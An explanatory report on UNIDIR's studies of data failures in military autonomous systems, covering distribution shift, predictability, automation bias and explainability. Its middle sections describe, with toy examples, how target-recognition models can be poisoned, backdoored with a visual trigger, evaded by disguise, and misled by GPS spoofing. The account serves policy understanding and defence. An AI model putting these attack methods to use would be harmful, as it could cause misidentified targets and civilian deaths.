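# UNIDIR's research on data failures, poisoning and spoofing in military autonomous systems

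## What UNIDIR is, and how data can make an autonomous system fail

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is an autonomous research institute within the United Nations. It is based in Geneva and works on disarmament, arms control and international security. Since 2013 it has studied autonomy in weapons, including the data these systems rely on. A military system that acts with little human input depends on its training data and on what its sensors pick up in the field. Either can be incomplete, out of date or deliberately false.

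France proposed the Institute in 1978, and it began in 1980 as part of the UN's training and research institute. According to United Nations records, the General Assembly made it autonomous in 1982, and its statute took effect on 1 January 1985. A Board of Trustees oversees it, and the Secretary-General appoints its Director, who reports to the General Assembly every year. Its staff do research, advise governments, train diplomats and host talks. They have no power over states and cannot inspect a weapon, demand test records or halt a deployment, so a UNIDIR recommendation has effect only if a government acts on it.

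Nearly all of UNIDIR's funding is voluntary. The *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026) puts revenue for 2025 at $12.7 million, down from $14.3 million the year before. The UN's regular budget supplied about $786,000, or 6 per cent, of the 2025 total. The European Union and Germany each gave roughly $2 million and Microsoft gave $250,000. All five permanent members of the Security Council contributed, though China gave $20,000 and Russia $100,000. Donors earmarked 44 per cent of their money for specific purposes and 49 per cent for a research programme, leaving 7 per cent for the Institute to spend as it chose.

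Most of the work on autonomy comes from UNIDIR's Security and Technology Programme. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), which summarises that work, lists the programme's supporters as Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and Microsoft. For 2023, UNIDIR's *Artificial intelligence* page adds Czechia and Italy and omits Norway. Some of these funders also take part in the negotiations that the research is meant to inform, and Microsoft sells computing services to armed forces. That doesn't show that any funder shaped a finding, but it is a reason to judge each report on its evidence. The reports carry the UN's name, but their authors alone are responsible for the views in them and do not speak for the United Nations.

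The main audience is the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). Its members are state delegations, which meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon, and try to reach recommendations by consensus. Spazian and her co-authors counted 15 in-depth UNIDIR studies from 2013 to 2021 and matched the findings to the Group's agenda, from the technical characteristics of weapons to legal review. States have not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon system, but a common working definition is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action.

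The audience for this work has since grown. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI that covers more than weapons. Digital Watch's *UNIDIR launches platform for AI peace and security policy* (2026) gave 17 June 2026 as the launch date of a UNIDIR Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security.

### The reports

An annotated list from UNIDIR runs to 25 papers on AI and autonomy between 2014 and 2023, and several more have followed. These bear most directly on failures of data, or on what states might do about them:

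- 2019: *The Role of Data in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. A primer on the chain from the creation of military data to their use, and on threats to their integrity.
- September 2020: *The Black Box, Unlocked*, by Arthur Holland Michel. A study of what "predictable" and "understandable" mean for military AI.
- 2021: *Known Unknowns*, also by Holland Michel. An account of common data issues in military autonomous systems, and of failures that are certain to come in some form but that nobody can foresee in detail.
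- 2021: *Table-Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Findings from regional exercises with 198 experts from 75 countries.
- 2021: *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, the summary by Spazian and colleagues.
- 2022: *Human-Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*. An analysis of the screens and controls through which operators supervise a system.
- October 2023: *AI and International Security*, by Ioana Puscas. A taxonomy of the risks that AI poses to peace and security.
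- November 2023: *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, by Harry Deng. A primer on artificial training data.
- July 2024: *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, by Puscas. A framework for steps between states to reduce mistrust, with input from a workshop and surveys.
- July 2025: UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025). A ten-step road map with multilateral, regional and national recommendations.
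- February 2026: *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, by Yasmin Afina. Takeaways from five regional consultations held in 2025.

### From training data to a target

A target recogniser on a drone might be a program that takes a picture of a vehicle and outputs either "tank" or "truck". Engineers build it from examples rather than from a written rule for what a tank looks like. They collect thousands of pictures, and people label each one correctly. A training algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The engineers test the model on pictures they held back from the same collection, and if it does well enough, they freeze it and install it.

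In use, the drone's sensor takes a new picture of a real vehicle. The model scores each label and outputs the one with the higher score. That output may go to an operator's screen. In an autonomous weapon system, it goes to the part that selects and engages the target.

Poisoning happens at the start of this chain, when someone changes the pictures or labels used to train the model. Spoofing happens at the other end, when someone interferes with the sensor or alters the object in front of it. Distribution shift is a mismatch between the training data and the data the system receives in use, and it can arise with or without an enemy.

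UNIDIR uses a broader term, "data issues". Spazian and colleagues write that all autonomous systems are vulnerable to these, and that the most common are incomplete data, low-quality data, false data, and differences between the data used in development and the data encountered in deployment. The last is close to distribution shift. Poisoning and spoofing are two ways an adversary can introduce false data.

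As a simplified example, suppose the recogniser uses only a single heat reading. Trucks in the training data average 40 and tanks average 80, and the training algorithm sets the boundary halfway between them, at 60. The recogniser then outputs "tank" for anything above 60.

### Distribution shift

Write x for an input, y for its true label, and P(x, y) for how often the two occur together. Distribution shift means:

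P_train(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y)

On a hot day every vehicle might read 15 higher, so a truck that would have read 50 reads 65 and the system labels it a "tank". A new camera or a truck model missing from the training pictures can have a similar effect.

The recogniser's alarms can also become less reliable when the mix of vehicles changes, even if each kind of vehicle looks the same as before. Suppose the recogniser flags 95 per cent of tanks correctly and wrongly flags 5 per cent of trucks. If half the test pictures show tanks, an output of "tank" is right 95 per cent of the time. Suppose the drone then flies over a road where one vehicle in a hundred is a tank. Out of 10,000 vehicles, it flags 95 of the 100 tanks and 495 of the 9,900 trucks, so an output of "tank" is right about 16 per cent of the time. The model's error rates on tanks and trucks have not changed, but an operator who remembers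 the figure of 95 per cent would badly overestimate the chance that a given alarm is right.

The correct label for an image can change too. If a system labelled vehicles "military" or "civilian" and an enemy began to move soldiers in ordinary lorries, the correct label for those lorries would change even though they looked the same as before. The enemy could cause this shift without knowing that the recognition system exists.

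Taken literally, the formula holds almost everywhere, since no two places or seasons are identical, so it does not predict a failure by itself. Many differences, such as the colour of the sky, may leave every output unchanged. The important measure is how much accuracy the system keeps despite the difference. To measure that, engineers need labelled data from the place of use, because the pictures they held back come from the same collection as the training data. Such data are hard to get before a war starts. Spazian and colleagues make the related point that reviewers of new weapons would have to determine whether the training and testing environments closely match the proposed operational ones.

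### Poisoning and backdoors

In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the training data so that the trained model behaves wrongly. Let D be the clean data, A the attacker's samples, and L the penalty for a wrong output. The model that results is:

f_poisoned = the f that minimises Σ L(f(x), y) over all (x, y) in D ∪ A

The training algorithm works as designed, but it cannot separate A from D. In the heat example, suppose the clean data contain 80 trucks with an average reading of 40. An attacker adds 20 false records labeled "truck", each with a reading of 100. The average for trucks rises to 52, and the boundary moves from 60 to 66. The system now labels a tank that reads 63 as a truck.

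The attacker needs access to the data before training ends, which could come through a public image collection or a contractor who does the labelling. If a system keeps retraining on what it collects in the field, an enemy could also poison its data after deployment by staging scenes for its sensors to record. Spazian and colleagues note that the findings of a legal review may need regular revision where machine-learning elements change over time. This point also applies to poisoning, though they don't make that connection.

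Crude poisoning of this kind makes the model worse in general, so a test on clean data has a fair chance of exposing it. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, which makes it harder to find. An attacker might add training pictures of tanks with a small yellow square on the turret, all labelled "truck". Training on these pictures makes the model treat the square as strong evidence for "truck". The model stays accurate on pictures without the square, so it can score highly on an ordinary test. The attacker can later paint yellow squares on real tanks so that the model classifies them as trucks.

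Testing can reveal a backdoor only if the tests include its trigger, which the testers do not know. Inspecting the training data cannot rule out a backdoor either, because someone with access to the finished model can plant one by altering its internal numbers directly. A military that buys a ready-made model and adapts it may inherit a backdoor from the supplier even if its own data is clean.

### Spoofing and evasion

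Spoofing means feeding false signals or appearances to a system in use. An inflatable tank is an old example, and it can fool a human observer as well. An evasion attack is the form of spoofing aimed at a trained model: the attacker alters an input so that the model misclassifies it. With δ for the alteration and ε for a limit on its size:

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), while y(x + δ) = y(x) and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

An adversarial example is an input with a small change that alters the output but not the true label. A tank that reads 63 is above the clean boundary of 60. If its crew hangs wet netting over the engine and lowers the reading to 58, the output becomes "truck" even though the vehicle is still a tank.

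With one heat reading, the trick works only on vehicles already near the boundary. An image gives an attacker many more values to change. Suppose a model computes its score for "tank" as a weighted sum over 10,000 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1 and weights of size 0.1, some positive and some negative. Random changes of 0.01 to each pixel mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.1. An attacker who knows the weights can change every pixel by the same 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the score, reducing it by 10. Each change is too slight for a person to notice. Real image models are more complicated, but the same accumulation of tiny changes helps explain why they can be so sensitive.

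An enemy in the field can rarely alter individual pixels in an image. It usually has to paint, cover or mark a physical object, and the effect has to survive changes in distance, angle and light. Success on digital images in a laboratory is therefore limited evidence that an attack would work on a battlefield.

An evasion attack and a backdoor can look the same while a drone is operating, because in both cases an odd mark on a vehicle can lead to the wrong output. A backdoor requires someone to have tampered with the model beforehand, while evasion exploits a weakness that nobody planted. Even a military with complete control of its training data therefore remains exposed to evasion.

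### False navigation signals

Some spoofing does not involve machine learning. A satellite navigation receiver works out its position from the arrival times of radio signals from at least four satellites. Each signal carries the time it was sent, and the receiver multiplies the delay by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. Four distances let the receiver solve for its three coordinates and the error in its clock.

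A spoofer transmits imitation signals, slightly stronger than the real ones, and the receiver locks on to them. The spoofer shifts the receiver's computed position by delaying the signals by different amounts, since an equal delay would mostly change the computed clock error. Radio waves cover about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so very small timing changes are enough. The open civil GPS signal has a public format and carries no cryptographic proof of its origin. Encrypted military signals are much harder to imitate, though an attacker may still be able to record and rebroadcast them.

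The drone's guidance software then subtracts the false position from the position of its next waypoint, steers accordingly, and takes the drone to the wrong place. This happens even though every line of code is correct, and the software has no training data to inspect and no learned decision boundary for an attacker to exploit. If the operators have confined the drone's attacks to a certain area, the software will apply that limit around the wrong ground, and even a flawless target recogniser would not help.

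Unlike spoofing, jamming covers the real signals with noise and leaves the receiver without a position, so software can detect the loss and switch to a fallback. A spoofed receiver keeps producing a plausible position. Designers can compare that position with the output of an inertial unit, which tracks movement by adding up the craft's accelerations. But inertial errors grow with time, so the comparison has to allow some margin, and a spoofer can try to shift the position slowly enough to stay within it.

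## Conceptual analysis: predictability, understandability and trust

A drone that steers by a false navigation signal works as its engineers built it to, but flies somewhere its operators did not expect. Whether that drone is "predictable" depends on what the word means. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), written for UNIDIR, addresses this problem, starting from the demand that AI should do what people expect, and for intelligible reasons. It then asks what predictability and understandability mean, how much of each a weapon needs in a given use, and how anyone could assure that level.

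UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines* (2020), the press release for the study, describes "significant ambiguity" about the terms "predictability" and "understandability", although they were central to the debate on military AI. The "black box" in the study's title is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose inner workings they cannot follow.

### What a system will do, and why

Predictability is how well people can anticipate what a system will do, and understandability is how well they can tell why. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, define predictability in much the same way, as the degree to which one can answer the question of what an AI system will do. They add that this covers incorrect outcomes as well as correct ones.

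With that addition, a system can be predictable without working well. A recogniser that labels every vehicle "truck" is useless but perfectly predictable, because anyone who has watched it briefly knows what to expect. A rule requiring weapons to be predictable therefore does not, by itself, require them to be accurate or lawful.

Predictability can help a commander keep a system away from the conditions in which it fails. Suppose recogniser A mislabels 8 per cent of vehicles, and nobody can find a pattern in the errors. Recogniser B makes no errors by day and mislabels 20 per cent of vehicles at night, so it averages 10 per cent if half the traffic comes at night. B has the worse average, but a commander who knows the pattern can avoid its errors by switching it off at dusk, which is not possible with A. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) deals with such trade-offs in AI generally,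 and argues for putting predictability ahead of performance. An army that expects attacks at night might reasonably disagree, because it would need the recogniser after dusk.

### One quality without the other

A camera system at the gate of a supply depot can be predictable without being understandable. Suppose it processes images with a neural network that has fifty million adjustable numbers. Schraagen (2024) calls the functioning of networks this large inherently incomprehensible to humans. "Inherently" may be too strong, since researchers can trace parts of what some networks compute, but the guards using the system won't be able to follow its calculations.

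The engineers freeze the network and test it on 10,000 vehicles under the gate's own lamps, and it gets 300 wrong. If the traffic and lighting stay the same, they can expect roughly 300 errors in the next 10,000 vehicles, but they can't say which vehicles it will get wrong. If the software contains no random element, they can run an exact copy on any single picture to learn in advance what the installed network will output. They can do all this without knowing why it produces that output.

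A loitering weapon, a drone that circles until it finds a target, illustrates the reverse case. One might be programmed only to patrol a certain square for six hours and dive on the first radar that transmits on a listed frequency. A new recruit could learn this rule in a minute, but the operator who launches the drone cannot predict which radar it will hit, or when, because that depends on who switches one on. It might strike an air-defence battery in the first ten minutes, a similar radar beside a clinic in the fifth hour, or nothing at all.

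The operator can reduce this uncertainty by choosing a smaller square or a shorter patrol, without learning anything more about the software. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) describes limits on the type of target and the place of use, along with supervision during the attack, as forms of human control widely accepted in the GGE on LAWS. Such limits can make a weapon more predictable without making it any more understandable.

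Simple rules can also combine in ways that nobody foresaw. Spazian and colleagues warn of hidden interactions, within or between systems, that create feedback loops and unintended risks. If two rival air-defence systems were each programmed to keep their alert level one step above the other's, both would climb to the maximum, and neither side's engineers could have predicted this from their own code alone.

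### Why neither quality has a fixed value

In a summary that draws on Holland Michel's study, Spazian and colleagues write that predictability and understandability are "not static or universally measurable qualities". Both depend on the operator's capacity to understand the system, the environment and other external factors. Spazian and colleagues also call autonomous weapons inherently unpredictable and uninterpretable. That seems too sweeping, because the term might cover a ship's gun that fires at anything approaching fast over an empty sea, which would be fairly predictable. The narrower claim, that both qualities vary with the setting and the user, holds up well.

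For example, the heat-based recogniser labels a vehicle "tank" if its reading is above 60. Suppose truck readings are spread evenly between 30 and 50. On a mild day, anyone can predict that every truck will be labelled "truck". If hot weather adds 15 to each reading, one truck in four will be labelled "tank", even though the software still makes the same comparison. An engineer with a thermometer and a record of each truck's usual reading can still predict every label. An operator in a distant control room without them cannot tell which trucks will be mislabelled. A single predictability score for the recogniser would therefore have to specify both the weather and who is making the prediction.

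Failures caused by an enemy are harder to predict than those caused by weather. Engineers could measure how often heat causes false alarms over a summer and then forecast the rate, but an enemy chooses which vehicle to disguise and when. If three tanks in a hundred hide their heat under wet netting, the recogniser may still label 97 per cent of tanks correctly, even though the three it misses could be leading an assault. Once operators learn to look for netting, the enemy has a reason to try something else, so the old error rate is a poor guide to how the recogniser will perform in the next attack.

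Falsified data can lower predictability without lowering understandability. If an enemy puts a cheap transmitter on a listed frequency beside a civilian building, the loitering weapon will dive on it. An engineer who reads the log can explain the strike completely, though nobody predicted it. A backdoor lowers both, because the people who built the model are wrong about what it will do and what it has learned. In a 2025 submission on military AI, UNIDIR lists the quality, availability and biases of data among the problems that may lead to unpredictable and harmful outcomes, including violations of international law.

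Understandability also depends on who needs to understand the system and when. An operator may have only seconds to make a decision during an attack. A reviewer has more time, but Spazian and colleagues write that an assessment after use has to establish why the system behaved as it did and whether those responsible reasonably anticipated its effects. The explanation a reviewer needs could be too detailed for an operator to use in the time available.

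When a system continues to learn in use, Puscas notes, even its developers often cannot follow how its internal model changes. Trainers have no fixed model to teach, because the system will learn different things during training and on operations. One expert she interviewed points out that the operator's picture of the system, the situation on the ground and the AI model itself can all change. A soldier who once understood the system well may be mistaken about it a few months later.

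Researchers also use these terms inconsistently. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, uses "transparency" to cover explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability. Puscas uses it more narrowly, for displays that show in real time what a system is doing, and uses "explainability" for accounts of what it did. She describes interpretability as giving a person enough information to predict an outcome, which brings it close to predictability. Two governments could therefore both promise "transparent" military AI and build quite different systems.

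### Trust and automation bias

Puscas takes her definition of calibrated trust from research on automation. A person's trust is calibrated when it corresponds to what the system can do. Over-trust means relying on the system too much, and under-trust means relying on it too little.

Operators have to calibrate their trust to the data the system encounters. Accepting every alarm from the recogniser is fairly sensible at the test site, but reckless on the road with few tanks, where most alarms are false.

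Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output despite reasons to doubt it, or to stop looking for such reasons. Spazian and colleagues point out that it can also undermine safety measures. Engineers may add backup components to reduce accidents, but these can make a system more complex and weaken the operator's oversight. In her 2023 risk taxonomy for UNIDIR, Puscas extends the concern to relations between states, arguing that a mistaken view of what an AI system can do may lead to over-reliance or under-reliance, and then to escalation.

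High reliability can make over-trust worse. Puscas describes an "automation conundrum" in which the more automated and reliable a system becomes, the less likely its supervisors are to notice critical information and take over when they need to. Suppose a system makes one error in 10,000 outputs and an operator sees 50 outputs a day. The operator would encounter an error about once every 200 days on average, so many operators could finish a posting without seeing one. They would have good reason to trust the system and almost no practice at detecting its errors. Distribution shift could then produce a run of errors in a single afternoon. Improving a system's average accuracy may therefore weaken the human check on it, which is a problem for any policy that relies on both.

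Puscas considers it unreasonable to expect even trained operators to stay constantly vigilant while supervising a system. The remedies she reports are having operators search for defined objects, prompting them to check the system's status, and above all giving them meaningful work. Training also has to cover where a system is weakest. She cites a US Army psychologist's conclusion that an automated system with a badly trained crew is fully automated in practice, whatever controls are on the screen.

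Much of the evidence behind these claims comes from other fields. Puscas says that the vast majority of the research concerns automated systems, which behave more predictably than autonomous ones, and she borrows several lessons from cars. Preliminary studies of cars found a dangerous zone between partial and high automation, where drivers crash because they overestimate how much the car is handling. These findings support the general point about calibration, but drivers on public roads don't face an enemy trying to deceive the car.

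Her main military case is the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. According to Puscas, a badly designed display led the crew to identify the airliner as a fighter and to believe that it was descending towards them. Overconfidence in the ship's Aegis combat system then kept them from challenging the identification. The case shows how serious the combination of a bad display and too much trust can be, but not how much each contributed to the mistake. A better display might have prevented it even with an overconfident crew. Puscas also finds that confusing displays and poor training contributed to the Patriot missile accidents of 2003.

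### Whether explanations make reliance safer

Many people conclude that operators should understand the systems they use. In *Predictability & understanding technology*, a podcast by the organisation Article 36, Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021) call such understanding crucial to human control. Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025) make a similar claim in the title of their paper, *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*.

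There is a good case for making autonomous systems understandable. Someone who knows that a recogniser relies on heat alone will be wary of it on a hot day. Puscas cites studies in which information about a system's uncertainty improved people's performance, including when they had to take over from it. Explanations can also help with tampered models. A common technique called LIME estimates how much each feature of an input contributed to the output by making small changes to the input and recording how the output changes. If a model labels a tank with a yellow square on its turret a "truck", LIME might show that the square led to that answer and so expose a backdoor. But this works only if someone runs LIME on a picture that contains the square, and Puscas notes that the technique is sometimes unreliable.

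Her objections to explanations are more troubling. Explanations can overwhelm people with detail, reinforce a mistaken picture of the system, or take up time an operator doesn't have. Users can interpret the same explanation differently. Explanations can also lead people to accept an answer they should have checked, which produces the over-trust they were supposed to prevent.

A simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose an operator reviews 100 labels. Without explanations, she accepts 80 per cent of the right labels and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. With persuasive explanations, she accepts 95 per cent of the right labels and 80 per cent of the wrong ones. In test conditions 90 of the 100 labels are right, and after a distribution shift only 50 are. These are invented numbers, chosen to show the mechanism:

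| Conditions | Explanations shown | Wrong labels accepted | Right labels rejected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | No | 4 | 18 | 22 |
| Test | Yes | 8 | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| Shifted | No | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Shifted | Yes | 40 | 2.5 | 42.5 |

In test conditions, the explanations cut total mistakes by almost half, so someone running a trial in those conditions would probably recommend them. After the shift, they increase total mistakes. In both conditions, they also double the number of wrong labels she accepts, and if a wrong label means an attack on a civilian lorry, that number matters far more than the total.

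Explanations would help if they made users more likely to accept correct labels and less likely to accept wrong ones. This has to be tested for each display, and Puscas gives no figures for how often displays succeed or fail. She reports that researchers disagree about what to measure. Some judge whether an explanation is complete, logical and easy to absorb. Others measure whether it helps people perform better or understand the system more accurately. An explanation could meet the first standard and still make users worse at spotting errors.

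A confidence score may be no safer than a full explanation. Puscas describes a screen that shows an 87 per cent probability that something is a legitimate target. She asks whether 87 per cent is enough to justify an attack, what the other 13 per cent means, and whether the screen should present the figure as certainty or as uncertainty.

Distribution shift adds a further problem. Suppose that score was based on half of all vehicles being tanks. The evidence in the picture then favours "tank" by odds of 87 to 13, or about 6.7 to 1. On a road where one vehicle in a hundred is a tank, the starting odds are 1 to 99. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 0.068 to 1, so the screen would still show 87 when the probability of a tank was roughly 6 per cent.

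A simpler interface doesn't remove the difficulty either. The 2012 version of the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Puscas warns that people may mistake this for a call for simplicity. Many specialists she draws on think a simple interface merely hides a system's complexity from its user.

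### Relying on things nobody can explain

The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood describes a growing body of research on making AI understandable to the people it affects, in the military and elsewhere. The strongest reply to calls for explainable weapons is that soldiers already depend on much that they cannot explain. Medics give drugs without knowing their chemistry, and patrols follow explosives-detection dogs without knowing how the dogs tell scents apart. Officers also rely on the judgement of other people, whose accounts of their own reasons are often unreliable. If a good record is enough to justify relying on the drug and the dog, it isn't obvious why AI should have to meet a higher standard.

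The comparison with drugs and dogs works only as long as the record still applies. Drugs are tested on people like the patients who take them in the field, and a handler who has worked with a dog for months knows when it is tired. But a target recogniser may have an excellent record from one desert and then be used in a city in winter, against an enemy who has studied it. Schraagen notes that small changes to an image can easily fool a neural classifier, which makes a good record on ordinary images less reassuring.

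Operators need to know a network's limits: which conditions it was tested in, how it tends to fail there, and how to tell that conditions have changed. A dog handler has this kind of knowledge about the dog. Operators don't necessarily need to know how the network computes its answer. That knowledge is much more useful to the people who build, test and investigate a system, because they have to find the cause of a failure and correct it. Much of the dispute over explainability comes from using that one word for both needs.

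The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) asks whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome. In the law of war, a discriminating attack is one that distinguishes military targets from civilians. A weapon's record could show that it makes this distinction well, even if nobody can explain how. But a commander can't rely on that record when using the weapon in unfamiliar conditions, and without an explanation has little other basis for judging whether it will distinguish them there.

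More understanding can also shift the blame for a failure. Puscas suggests that if a system were fully transparent, responsibility for an error might fall entirely on its operator. Spazian and colleagues report a similar finding from earlier UNIDIR work, that requiring people to understand and anticipate these systems may place a heavier burden of responsibility on them than conventional weapons do. An army could install an explanation panel that considerably strengthens its own legal position while barely improving its operators' decisions.

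### What definitions can and cannot settle

Careful definitions can expose incompatible demands. A state cannot consistently say that its weapon will keep learning in the field and that tests before deployment have established how it will behave. Requiring operators to understand a weapon does not guarantee that they can predict its behaviour, as the radar-hunting drone shows. The 2020 study calls for thresholds, but a minimum level of predictability means little until someone specifies the environment and the user.

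Estimating how often a weapon will fail means counting failures in trials, but even a set of trials without a failure proves less than it may appear to. A system that fails on average once in every hundred uses would still get through 300 independent trials without a failure about 5 per cent of the time. So 300 trials without a failure cannot comfortably rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent, even under the conditions tested.

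## Desk studies of data failure, 2019 to 2023

Trials measure failures only under the conditions that testers thought to include. Between 2019 and 2023, three authors writing for UNIDIR examined what could go wrong with a system's data under other conditions. They used published research, news reports and interviews, and ran no experiments of their own. Such studies can show that a failure is possible and how it would happen, but not how often it does.

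### The data chain

In 2019 the international discussion of military machine learning dealt much more with algorithms than with the data behind them. Kostopoulos (2019) wrote *The Role of Data in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a short primer for non-technical readers, to correct this. She divides the life of data into four stages: creation, collection, organisation and use. People and machines can both act at every stage. A soldier creates data by taking a photograph, and a computer does so by logging who has signed in. An analyst may pick out satellite images by hand, or software may scan for them. People still had the largest role in deciding how to use data, though armed forces could hand more of those decisions to machines.

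Errors can enter this chain without enemy action. Kostopoulos gives the example of an analyst who hears that certain air manoeuvres are a form of deception and codes them that way. The software then labels every such manoeuvre as deception, even when it isn't. She classes this as confirmation bias, the habit of interpreting information to fit existing beliefs. She also suggests that data scientists who first learn about data through electronic warfare may later give that kind of data too much weight. These cases are hypothetical, and she doesn't measure how much such habits distort a real dataset.

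Ordinary testing may also miss such errors. If the same analysts label both the training and test data, and wrongly label 10 per cent of manoeuvres as deception, a model that reproduces their labels perfectly will score 100 per cent while misclassifying one manoeuvre in ten.

Her chapter on attacks covers corrupting data, blocking access to them and stealing them. She calls the first "data poisoning" and uses the term broadly to include deceiving a sensor in the field as well as tampering with training data. Her most alarming example is an attack on labels, in which an intruder changes image data so that a system recognises ambulances and hospitals as valid military targets. An intruder could also change the heat threshold at which a weapon fires. If truck readings are spread evenly between 30 and 50, lowering the recogniser's boundary from 60 to 40 makes it classify half of all trucks as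 tanks, without any change to the training images.

Attackers can block data by jamming a sensor or flooding it with meaningless signals. They can also steal the training data and its labels, which lets them work out how the system will react to a given input and test disguises in advance. The victim may never notice the theft, because the system keeps working as before. Kostopoulos points out that contractors and research organisations also hold such data, so a thief has several possible targets.

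She closes with five questions for policymakers and answers none of them:

- Which national or international bodies should offer guidance on standards for military data?
- How can developers show that they have dealt with data risks when their software is secret?
- How could armed forces be more open about their use of data, and is such openness desirable?
- What indicators would help operators and commanders judge the quality and integrity of data?
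- What must governments do to secure every point in the chain?

The question about indicators comes closest to describing something an engineer could build. A display could warn an operator when the air temperature is outside the tested range. It would give a warning on the hot day when trucks look like tanks, but not when a yellow square triggers a backdoor, because the rest of that picture is normal. Quality and integrity probably need separate indicators, although Kostopoulos puts them in one question.

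### Four data issues

Two years later, Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, concentrated on the data that a system collects while it operates. These data must be complete, relevant, accurate and consistent with the data that engineers used to develop and test the system, which is hard to achieve in war. Data commonly fall short in four ways: they are incomplete, low-quality, false or mismatched. Most of the military examples come from press coverage in May 2021, which did not always distinguish Holland Michel's examples from the reporters' own.

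Data are incomplete when the system lacks something it needs, perhaps because smoke hides part of a scene, a sensor breaks or an enemy jams a signal. Holland Michel described one such case to Kelsey Atherton for the Popular Science article *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*. Some people propose limiting autonomous weapons to attacks on other machines, such as uncrewed drones. Holland Michel said that if such a weapon collected incomplete data about a building, it could still end up targeting people. The risk depends heavily on how the software handles missing data. If it records "no people detected" both when it has searched a room and when it couldn't see into the room, the next program to use that record can't tell whether the room was searched.

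Data is low-quality when a sensor delivers a poor reading. Deng's *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2023) lists dust, smoke, vibration, contaminants and worn sensors among the causes. An *Economist* article, excerpted in Law in Action's *Smart Weapons Who Make Many Mistakes*, gives Holland Michel's example of a speck of dust on a sensor, which in a particular light might lead an algorithm to classify a civilian object as a military one. A person watching the video would probably notice that the speck stays put while the scene moves, but a classifier that processes each frame separately cannot detect this.

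False data can be complete and clear. Popular Science describes a hypothetical autonomous scout that takes its location from a nearby phone mast. An adversary feeds it false information, and the scout marks the wrong street as safe for soldiers. The magazine's other examples of deception, an altered speed sign and a labelled apple, come from civilian experiments.

Data can also be complete, clear and true but still differ from the data the system learned from. The *Economist* article calls this the biggest problem, and says that a weapon trained on examples of Russian uniforms will be less reliable against Chinese ones. Deng writes that pictures from a high-flying drone, which are taken at steep angles, may be largely useless for training a drone that flies low. He also reports a US Army Research Laboratory experiment in which a classifier did badly on pictures taken from directly above a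 person, building or tank, but improved as the angle became shallower. The researchers thought this might be because it had learned from pictures taken on the ground. The experiment is better evidence than the uniforms or the phone mast, which nobody tested, though Deng gives no figures for how much accuracy the classifier lost.

The categories overlap. A speck of dust lowers the quality of a picture, but it is also a mismatch with the training data, since a model trained on many dusty pictures might cope with it. Counts of failures by type would therefore depend on how an investigator sorted such cases. The four categories are more useful as a checklist for engineers, who might repair each type of failure differently: with another sensor, a cleaner lens, a way to authenticate a signal, or new training data.

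### A tree and a person in the same box

One error appeared in publicity from FLIR, a sensor company. Breaking Defense (2020) reported on a FLIR demonstration that featured a drone called Skyraider. David Viens, a vice-president at FLIR, said the drone's neural network eased the operator's workload through "autonomous target selection", and he described an algorithm that could distinguish armed people from unarmed ones and military vehicles from civilian ones. In the accompanying video, the software briefly put the same recognition box around a tree as around a person walking through a car park a few feet away, and a still shows both labelled as people.

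Popular Science used the episode in its preview of *Known Unknowns* to illustrate how data errors could matter in combat. A weapon that fires at trees wastes ammunition, while one that makes the reverse error may kill somebody.

This video supports only limited conclusions. It shows a single error, which gives no error rate and, according to the report, was brief. Some tracking software acts on a label only if it persists over many frames, and with such software a momentary mistake would do little harm. An operator who was watching might also have dismissed it. An outsider cannot tell which data issue caused the error, or whether any did. The model may have been too weak to tell upright shapes apart, even with excellent data.

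The video does count against the sales pitch. Software has to find a person before it can decide whether that person is armed, so a mistake about trees reduces confidence in its ability to tell who is armed. The company also presumably chose footage that showed its product at its best.

### How an error passes from one system to the next

According to Spazian and colleagues, *Known Unknowns* treats autonomous weapons as "systems of systems", made up of sensors, moving parts, control interfaces and many other components as well as the AI. An error in one part can then produce what Holland Michel calls "cascading effects". For example, a mislabelled tree matters more if another system, or a soldier who never saw the tree, acts on the label.

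In an example he gave to Popular Science by email, a reconnaissance drone receives spoofed or bad data and classifies an area as very unlikely to contain civilians. Soldiers act on that assessment without necessarily knowing it is faulty, and in a fast-moving fight they might have no time to check it.

Errors can grow as data passes between systems because each system usually passes on less information than it has. Suppose the drone's software estimates a 20 per cent chance that civilians are in a building, and marks anything below 25 per cent as "clear". The map then shows the building in green, which a planning program interprets as "no civilians", so it recommends a larger bomb. Every component has worked as specified, but the recommendation doesn't account for the 20 per cent chance that civilians are inside.

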